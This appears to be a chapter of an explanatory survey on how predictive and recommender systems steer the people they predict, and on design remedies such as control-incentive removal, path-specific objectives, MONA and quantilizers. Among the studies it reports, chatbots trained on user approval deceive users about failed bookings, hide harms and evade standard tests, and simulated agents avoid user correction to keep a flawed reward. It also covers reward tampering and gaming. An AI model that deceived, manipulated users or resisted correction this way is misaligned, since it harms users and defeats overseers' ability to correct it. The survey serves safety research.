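Without such a limit, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid any road that is forecast to be busy and crowd onto any road that is forecast to be quiet. A forecaster who refits to yesterday's traffic will then alternate between predicting "busy" and "quiet" for each road indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this case and show that convergence can fail if any one of their assumptions is dropped. They also prove that every stable predictor is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two kinds of predictor are almost the same if people hardly respond to the predictions.

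### A worked example

Suppose a system predicts how strong readers' taste for political commentary is, using a single number θ between 0 and 1 for everyone. It shows more commentary when θ is higher, which strengthens the average taste a little and makes readers more alike. Their tastes have mean 0.4 + 0.2θ and variance 1 − θ. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is the squared gap between prediction and mean, plus the variance:

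PR(θ) = (0.8θ − 0.4)² + 1 − θ.

To retrain, the company sets the next θ to the current mean. Starting from 0, this gives:

| Predictor | θ | Mean taste | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.16 |
| First refit | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Second refit | 0.48 | 0.496 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Third refit | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Stable predictor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
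| Optimal predictor | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |

Each refit leaves θ a fifth as far from 0.5 as before, because a change in θ moves the mean by only a fifth as much. The general theorem does not cover this example, since the spread of tastes changes too abruptly as θ approaches 1. The theorem's condition guarantees convergence, but refitting can converge without it.

The optimal predictor is wrong about every reader. It predicts 1 when everyone's taste is exactly 0.6, and its loss of 0.16 is the square of that error. Its entire advantage over the stable predictor comes from the way its exaggerated prediction removes all variation among readers. If the variance stayed at 1 whatever the system did, the best prediction would be 0.5, the same as the stable one.

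The predictor the company ends up with depends on how it searches. If it keeps refitting to the latest data, it will reach 0.5. Even if it started at 1, the next refit would give 0.6, readers would become more varied again, and further refits would return it to 0.5. But if the company tested many predictors on separate groups of readers, waited for each group to respond and kept the predictor with the lowest loss, it would choose 1. That would be steering, because the company would have selected the predictor for its effect on readers, even if nobody there knew why it did so well.

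The stable predictor can still harm readers even though it does not steer them. As side effects, retraining moved the mean taste from 0.4 to 0.5 and halved the variance. A predictor can meet the definition of stability whether or not readers are better off. Readers may have valued their differences, for example, or have been better informed with less commentary.

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin to show the same kind of exaggeration. The coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the forecast. When both influences are set to a moderate 0.2, the stable forecaster gives heads a 75 per cent chance when the feature is present, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal forecaster gives 83 per cent, which raises the true figure to 77 per cent. This makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, but the average squared error falls only slightly,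 from 0.188 to 0.183.

A stable forecaster's accuracy can hide its influence on the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It asks whether such predictors are valuable at all. A lender whose high interest rates caused the defaults it had predicted would have a perfect record, like the analyst whose forecast brought down a sound bank.

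Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a thought experiment about where such a system might end up. A company builds a machine that answers questions about the future and trains it only to be accurate. People around the project argue about whether it will learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. If training only fits the machine to the data it receives, it never rewards influence, and in the worked example such a machine would settle at 0.5. Influence can still be rewarded if another part of the process compares whole predictors by how accurate they are after people have reacted.

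### How a harmless learner can start to steer

Krueger and colleagues tested this possibility with very small learning problems. They call an incentive present if influencing the environment would raise the score, and revealed if the learning method would respond to it. A recommender that learns only from each immediate click may never learn to change its users, even if doing so would raise its score. The incentive is then hidden, but a seemingly minor change to the training method could reveal it.

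In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses one point in the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers set the agent's objective to count only the current round, so it should defect, and cooperation is a sign that it has learned to give up points now to get more later.

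Learners trained with ordinary methods almost never showed the unwanted behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often failed both tests. A few happened to behave in ways that made later rounds easier, so they scored better and were copied, although no learner had become more far-sighted.

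An outer layer of selection was not always necessary for cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it was also set to ignore future rewards. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too and was collecting the reward for that. This made cooperation look about as rewarding as defection. Setting a system's planning horizon to zero therefore does not guarantee that it will be short-sighted.

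The team's remedy was context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, though cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time with small populations and very frequent copying.

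The remedy did not work well in a third, more realistic experiment, which simulated a news service with several types of user. Users became more interested in the kind of article they saw at the top of the page, and how often they came back depended on how much the top article interested them. The service could therefore change both what its users liked and who its users were. In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

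Krueger and colleagues built this simulation so that every recommender changed its users. Their evidence for steering is that population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that, it changed them less, so a developer who tested an early, weak version could have concluded that population-based training was safer.

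### Recommenders that move preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two recommenders that were both scored on engagement. The myopic one chose what would engage the user now. The other used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence of recommendations, so it could benefit from changing what the user would like later.

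The users were simulated. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and nearly all users started at about 130 degrees. In some parts of the circle, users chose less randomly, which allowed a recommender to earn more engagement from them. Changes in preferences followed a model from economics, in which users drift towards preferences they expect the service to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues judged the items users chose by three standards: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

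| Value judged by | Myopic recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender did 31 per cent better than the myopic one on the usual measure, engagement at the time, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. This is good evidence of steering in the simulation, because the two systems differed only in whether they gained from later effects. A system that gains nothing from changing people may still change them a great deal. The myopic recommender also moved its users in the same direction, though less far, and its recommendations were worth about a third as much by their initial preferences as by engagement.

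Neither of the alternative standards is obviously right. Judging by initial preferences counts against a recommender whose articles on statistics have taught a reader to dislike sloppy reporting. Random recommendations only approximate life without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues use these standards to flag changes that deserve a closer look, and do not want a system that tries to freeze people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. The first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

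Companies cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model estimated that the long-term recommender had a value of 1.28 by users' initial preferences, but the true value was −0.08. It still correctly ranked that recommender below one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. A company using this method might therefore recognise the worse system but underestimate how bad it was.

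The experiment's main weakness is that its designers chose conditions that rewarded manipulation. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, not only on what a service is likely to offer. The results show that a recommender can learn to steer users when steering is rewarded, but not how often real services reward it.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbots can influence people more flexibly than a list of articles can, and developers increasingly want to train them on users' own feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the team then trained it to produce more of what earned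 good ratings. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested, but only some of it was steering. In conversations resembling therapy, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. In political conversations, they rewarded agreement. Each of these conversations had only one exchange, and the chatbot, like the recommender that offers the flattering column, learned to exploit desires and opinions its users already had.

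The clearest case of steering involved users who were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Because training rewarded high ratings, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

In the remaining setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error but could not see it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The team then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This was a less obvious way to change the situation so that nobody would complain about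 a missing ticket.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. An overseer who relied on those tests would have become more confident in the chatbot without good reason.

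The team also let the chatbot write down its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading what the user had said. Its account is therefore poor evidence of whether it is steering the user. A more reliable test is to compare systems trained with and without a reward for the effect, as in the recommender experiments.

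The simulated ratings limit what these results can show about ordinary users. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic, and rely mainly on the 2 per cent result, which requires only a few people to give this kind of feedback. When they tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where steering should bring more reward, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

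Later work gives another reason for caution about simulated users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative techniques in conversations with people about public policy. The most common techniques were appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on other groups. The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of its responses when the experimenters explicitly steered it towards them and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. Both rates were higher when the participants were simulated, probably because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. The experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how often a chatbot would behave this way. But the model in the 2026 study was not trained on the participants' approval, so the study does not test whether such training would make manipulation more common.

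Personalisation could make users easier to steer and the steering harder to notice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours fitting models to individuals but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a user's preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve the user's wishes. The user would then sincerely approve of the result, so asking whether they were satisfied would not reveal the change.

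A model's ratings can also lose their meaning when people choose which model to use. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns users who choose models along political lines, so that their feedback makes the models diverge. Each model may simply be adapting to the people who chose it, which is not steering. It would become steering if a model learned to put off users who disagreed with it because their departure raised its ratings. In either case, strong approval from a model's remaining users would be a poor reason for anyone else to defer to it.

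## Removing the reason to change the environment

A recommender cannot work without affecting its reader, so its designers cannot simply remove its power to steer the reader's taste. They can instead try to ensure that a change in taste no longer raises the system's score, even if the system can still cause one. This is stabilising in the sense of refraining from steering. Krueger's context swapping was a rough version of this approach, because when one learner changed a user, a different learner got the benefit.

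### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its score and circles for everything else, with arrows running from causes to effects. Three arrows are enough for a recommender that picks a week's reading and receives one rating at the end:

- recommendation → rating, because some articles please the reader more than others
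- recommendation → taste, because a week of reading can change the reader
- taste → rating, because the reader judges by the taste they have at the time.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects a variable without changing the decision's other effects. If that choice would affect its score, the agent has a control incentive over the variable. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. In the recommender's diagram, the chain through taste is recommendation → taste → rating.

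Suppose a week of careful reports leaves the reader's taste alone, a week of outraged columns changes it, and the ratings are as follows:

| Week's reading | Rating by original taste | Rating by changed taste |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reports | 7 | 4 |
| Outraged columns | 6 | 9 |

Reports get a rating of 7 and columns get a 9, so the recommender chooses columns. We can test for a control incentive by keeping the columns but giving the reader the taste that reports would have left them with. The rating then drops from 9 to 6, so three of the nine points come from the change in taste.

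Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the rating that a separate model predicts the original reader would give. This removes the arrow from taste to score. Reports now score 7 and columns 6, so the recommender chooses reports. The model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier articles, so it could, for example, learn how people respond to each article when they see it alone.

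A chain of arrows is a sign of possible steering, not proof of it. If the columns had scored 8 under the original taste, the recommender would have chosen them whether or not they changed anyone, although the change would still have added a point. The absence of a chain is more informative, because *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain passes through that outcome. These conclusions depend on the arrows being correct, and the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is.

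### Judging the future by today's rule

An agent might also raise its score by changing the rule that computes it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can alter their own reward function, the rule that assigns a score to each state of the world. Let S_t be the state at time t and Θ_t the rule in force at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises

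Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

so it gains if a more generous rule replaces the present one. A current-reward-function agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k),

which scores every future state by the rule in force now. A more generous rule tomorrow would add nothing to this sum.

The agent will still follow tomorrow's rule tomorrow, and its behaviour depends on whether the plan it makes today takes that into account. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks instead. The user corrects the rule if the agent passes by, and the agent can also flip the rewards by stepping on certain tiles.

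| Agent | Best behaviour by its own objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Current rule, taking later changes into account | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current rule, ignoring later changes | Does not avoid the user or touch the tiles, and collects diamonds |

The agent that takes later changes to its reward function into account keeps that function steady, even though it is wrong. It avoids the user because, once corrected, it would stop collecting rocks. The agent that ignores later changes plans as if it will always follow its current reward function. It therefore has nothing to gain by preventing a correction, and people can correct it even though it places no value on deference. It also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between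 the two designs depends on whether this protection matters more than the user's ability to make changes.

These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. That may be roughly true of a file on a computer, but it is false when a recommender's scoring rule is the reader's taste, because taste also affects how long the reader stays, what they look for and whom they talk to. A recommender that ignored changes in the rule could still gain from those effects.

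In another design, the agent scores the world by the rule the user would have settled on if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent can then plan for corrections without gaining from influencing them. But it has a reason to find out what that rule would have been, perhaps by questioning the user more forcefully than they would like. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

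### Scoring only some of the effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a general method that includes several of these designs as special cases. It is meant for what they call delicate parts of the world, for which it is hard to specify a good outcome and easy to cause harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The method has four steps:

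1. Choose the delicate variable and a default policy, such as recommending articles at random.
2. Estimate how the variable would develop under the default.
3. Simulate the effects of each possible action on everything else.
4. Score the action as if the delicate variable had developed as in step 2.

If Z is the delicate variable, a the action and ā the default, the score is M(a, Z_ā) instead of M(a, Z_a), so the action is scored using the value Z would have taken under the default. With careful reports as the default, this again gives 7 for reports and 6 for columns. If nobody can simulate the default, designers can assume that Z changes in some simple way, or freeze it at its present value. Current-reward-function agents use the frozen value, with the reward function as Z.

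In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way and has no reason to help them out of the river.

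The method needs estimates for situations that never occur, such as one where a reader has spent a week on outraged columns but has the taste of someone who read reports instead. Experiments alone cannot supply these estimates for effects over more than one time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service from Krueger's experiments, treating users' preferences, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate. Over 100 runs, three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and each added less than 15 per cent to training time. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift.

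Preferences still drifted under every method, and drifted somewhat even when the service chose articles at random, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see.

### Optimising through some channels only

Designers may not always have to remove an agent's incentive to change its environment, because some training methods never reward such changes. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* discusses systems that optimise through some channels and ignore others. For example, a predictor should reduce its errors by revising its beliefs, even though changing the world to match them would also work.

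Demski's explanation is that ordinary training on examples gives credit one example at a time. Suppose part of a neural network makes today's prediction slightly worse, losing 1 point, in a way that makes tomorrow's outcome easier to predict, gaining 5. Every part of the network that can exploit the easier outcome shares in tomorrow's gain, including parts that lost nothing today. The manipulative part is always a point behind those parts, so training gradually weakens it. Reinforcement learning is different because it is designed to give earlier actions credit for later rewards.

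In Krueger's experiments, population-based training probably revealed incentives to steer because it left no room for free riders, which context swapping brought back.

Demski tentatively concludes that selection processes produce partial agency by default. On this view, it would be a mistake to start with a system that exploits every channel and then add carefully balanced incentives to make it indifferent to some of them. Demski describes the argument as rough intuition and suspects that the concept of partial agency is confused. The argument also weakens if training produces a network with a single coherent planner inside it, since free riders could not easily share in the planner's gains. One commenter added, and Demski agreed, that a capable system might alter the recorded answer to the current question or the computer memory that stores its error. Short-sighted training would not discourage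 this, because the benefit is immediate.

### Indifference is not protection

A system with no reason to change the reader's taste also has no reason to preserve it. Suppose the recommender can also offer a week of lurid crime stories, which the original reader would rate 8 but which would leave them afraid to go out. With the path-specific score, the recommender chooses the crime stories, because 8 is more than 7. The reader ends up afraid, even though the recommender has not steered them, since their fear adds nothing to its score. Performatively stable predictors could also change people without gaining from it.

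The definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes such effects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) puts them in a separate category, "impact incentives", which covers every variable an agent will affect, intentionally or not.

Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection and say their method also needs the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already think for themselves while being influenced from many directions. But nobody knows how to prove that a variable is stable, though a single bad outcome can show that it isn't. A reader's taste in articles seems unlikely to be stable, because a good recommender shows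 people more of what they already like.

Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the method can also fail to remove the manipulation it targets. They describe a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. The player loses, decides that the mace is the key to winning and buys one. To prevent this, the designers make the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But the player has also learned how to use a mace by watching the opponent, and the prediction still takes that skill into account. Skill with a mace and a high opinion of maces always occur together in the system's data, so the data don't show which of them makes people buy. If the system's model attributes purchases to skill, it will keep matching new players with mace carriers.

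In reply, Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent without a control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer.

Another commenter on the essay showed that indifference can still help. Suppose a service suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves after declining one. The user accepts a post about cats half the time and a first post about pandas 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who reads one panda post will accept all the later ones. Five panda posts earn an average of 2 clicks, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts, so an ordinary system would suggest pandas and change the interests of users who accept the first one. An indifferent system, which assumes the user's interests will not change, calculates an average of only 0.66 clicks for pandas and suggests cats. It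 passes up a chance to gain clicks by changing the user, as its designers intended. To keep it from changing people by accident, they would have to add something else, such as a penalty on side effects.

### Which taste should count?

Freezing the reader's original taste, or imagining how it would have developed under a default policy, gives one version of the reader authority over the others. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any such choice works in general. They use a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change, partly because of what the system does. They call a system's influence incentivised if every optimal policy for its objective makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition is broader than that of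 a control incentive because it includes influence that is a side effect.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He would rate the first step of this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later step at +100. If the system counts his ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1). This total is positive when H is at least 3, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead converts him.

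Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the system keeps him believing them, and if he later changes his mind, it draws him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

Following a person's initial preferences can even lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition encourages him to become a poet, then keeps him working as one while he rates every step at −10. Its best plan always causes his preferences to change, even though it gains nothing from the change.

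Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each of them fails in at least one example:

| Preferences that judge each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at the time | The system converts Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Even a system that plans one step ahead gains by converting him |
| Those the person started with | Bob stays a believer, or Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
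| Those the person would have had without the system | Derek still becomes a poet |
| Those at the time, with any change to their natural development forbidden | The system can often do nothing at all |
| Those at the time, planning one step ahead | The system chooses clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

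Current-reward-function agents resemble the third row, and path-specific objectives with a default policy resemble the fourth.

The examples are tiny and show that failures are possible, not that they are common. They also assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful for a service whose purpose is to recommend things. But Carroll and colleagues make a more general point that does not depend on these details. The same numbers could describe Bob as a patient whom therapy had helped to see things differently, and then the influence on him could look desirable. A rule based only on the numbers therefore cannot tell good influence from bad. Even without control incentives, someone has to decide which version of a person deserves deference.

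Planning less far ahead is only a partial answer. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, that a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to make the change if the changed person can give higher average ratings than the original person ever would. But a short horizon can also create problems. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes users' trust in the service later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

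### Tests on language models

The closest thing to a test of these ideas on language models is *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a training method that combines a short horizon with a person's foresight. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it has improved the prospects for later steps. Training optimises each action for that sum alone and ignores what actually happens afterwards. A recommender trained this way would earn today's rating plus, say, an editor's opinion of how much the article will help the reader in the long run. It would gain nothing if the reader later became easier to please, unless the editor had approved of the step that led there.

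*MONA* uses the diagram criterion to show that such an agent has no control incentive over later states. In experiments that included two-step tasks for language models, ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step strategies for gaming the reward, and the method prevented them. This is encouraging evidence that removing an incentive can work in practice, although two-step tasks leave little room for the slow changes in taste that a recommender might cause.

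The method also depends heavily on the overseer. The system can still game the reward within a single step, for example by choosing articles that impress the editor but do little for the reader. *MONA* accepts this as the easier problem. The editor's forecast is another proxy, worth deferring to only if the editor can judge the long-term effects of articles chosen to win the editor's approval.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws an influence diagram of its own task, showing its available actions, outside factors and objectives. It consults the diagram before acting and revises it as it learns more. This may help the agent notice harmful consequences, and people can inspect the diagram. But the method does not change the agent's incentives, so it does not test whether an agent will leave people alone when it gains nothing by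 steering them.

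## Staying close to familiar behaviour

A recommender that gains nothing by changing its reader can still choose the week of lurid crime stories. It would be less likely to if its choices had to resemble those of a careful human editor, who would hardly ever fill a week that way. People have also checked the ratings mostly on articles that editors ordinarily choose. Keeping a machine's actions ordinary therefore preserves the conditions under which the proxy works, which is a form of stabilising.

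### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design of this kind called a quantilizer. It starts from base behaviour, a distribution γ (gamma) of ordinary actions, such as the choices an editor might make and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by the proxy M and picks one at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the editor. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the editor would ever take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

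A quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up the rest, so it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(a) is the probability it gives to action a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Suppose the proxy sometimes overstates the goal but never understates it, so that the discrepancy ξ is a hidden cost that is never negative. Then

E_Q[ξ] = Σ Q(a)·ξ(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·ξ(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[ξ].

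The expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of base behaviour when q is 0.1, and at most 1,000 times when q is 0.001.

Suppose an editor is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 articles. Forty are flattering columns, rated 9 but worth 4. Sixty are excellent reports, rated and worth 8, and the other 900 articles are rated and worth 6. The average discrepancy between rating and worth is 0.2.

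| q | Average rating | Average worth | Average discrepancy | Limit set by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.24 | 6.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 200 |

With q at 0.1, the quantilizer does better than both the editor and a maximiser. The discrepancy reaches the limit in the first three rows because every overrated article is near the top of the ranking. In the last row, the 200-point limit is correct but useless, since ratings only go up to ten.

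Best-of-N selection from γ makes any choice at most N times as likely, so the same bound holds with 1/q replaced by N.

### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

Suppose the designer knows the proxy and that its average discrepancy under base behaviour is at most k, but nothing else about where the errors are. The designer picks a distribution p over actions. An imagined adversary then places the discrepancy wherever it does the most harm, while keeping that average at or below k.

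The adversary's best move is to put all of it on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, r. This costs the designer k·r on average, so the guaranteed worth is

E_p[M] − k·r.

For a given r, the designer gets the highest average proxy value by making the top-ranked actions r times as likely as usual until their probabilities add up to 1. This policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/r. If the designer used an action that never occurs in base behaviour, the adversary could make it as bad as they liked without using up any of the limit.

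The best q depends on k. In the example, where k is 0.2, the best q is 0.1, which guarantees a worth of 6.4. If k were 0.02, the best q would be 0.04. If k were 0.3, the designer could do no better than copy the editor. If the best guaranteed worth is lower than the worth of doing nothing, the machine should do nothing.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proofs and compares quantilizers with other mixtures of imitation and optimisation. A machine that maximises a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to a person will usually settle on one action, and the adversary can put all the discrepancy on that action. A quantilizer caps each action's probability, which also blocks the rare, extreme actions that can defeat a divergence penalty when scores are heavy-tailed.

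The guarantee weakens if the proxy can understate the goal. A quantilizer takes some ordinary actions less often than a person would, and the proxy may have missed a large benefit from one of them. If actions can be up to c better than their scores, the worst-case loss rises from k/q to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With q at 0.1, each point of possible hidden benefit adds nine points to that loss. If hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximising.

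Carey (*When to use quantilization*, 2019) thinks an AI with a fully general task falls into the first of these cases, because even ordinary actions can have enormous consequences later. Quantilizing might suit narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward without falling, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, and the proxy was how far right it was. The third was pinball, where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three games and got lower true scores than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in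 the other two. Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. The team had recordings of only 380 pinball games, so the top 1 per cent contained about four games to learn from, which may partly explain the result there.

### Where base behaviour comes from

Records of people doing the task are the obvious source of base behaviour, but they limit what the machine can achieve. A quantilizer with q set to 0.001 performs about as well as a person's best attempt in a thousand. If a task needs a plan that no person would think of in a million attempts, q has to be so small that the bound allows a million times the usual hidden harm.

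A broader base would allow more inventive plans, but it would lose the evidence that the proxy is reliable. Almost no plan drawn uniformly from all possible plans would resemble one that people have tried and judged. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, among other decision rules.

Human records can also be a poor base if the people in them were already exploiting the proxy. When a reader of Carey's essay raised the case of teachers paid according to their students' test scores, Carey replied that if all the teachers exploit the tests as far as they can, the average error may have no limit. For the same reason, an editor who has spent years writing headlines for ratings would be a bad model for the recommender. The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design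 anyone could build.

### Ordinary steps and extraordinary plans

Suppose the editor puts an outraged column at the top of the page one day in ten, independently of other days, and these columns get the highest ratings. A quantilizer that chooses separately each day with q = 0.1 will pick an outraged column every day. The editor would run outraged columns all week only about once in ten million weeks. The bound still holds for each day, but the harm comes from a whole week of outrage, which changes the reader's taste.

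The natural reply is to quantilize over whole weeks, so that the machine could make the week of outrage at most ten times as likely, with a probability of no more than one in a million. Sampling a complete plan in advance is impractical when the machine has to react to events. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, points out that the machine can instead choose actions one at a time, as long as it draws each from the right distribution given the earlier ones. A reader of the essay objected that people can rarely divide plans up exactly, and an approximate division may bring the problem back.

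Choosing day by day is safe if the harm done on one day does not depend on the others, because the harms then add up. A version of the theory for Markov decision processes penalises a policy according to the largest factor by which it makes any state more frequent. A computer can find the best policy under this rule in a reasonable time. The rule discourages the machine from making a changed taste much more common, but only if someone knows that the reader's taste matters and includes it in the state.

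A machine might also reach its target by building a second machine that maximises the proxy. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximiser would be bizarre under its base behaviour. This is less reassuring if the base behaviour is that of software engineers, whose work includes building optimisers. Gillen accepts that some quantilizers would create a maximiser when modifying themselves or building a successor.

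### Rare disasters

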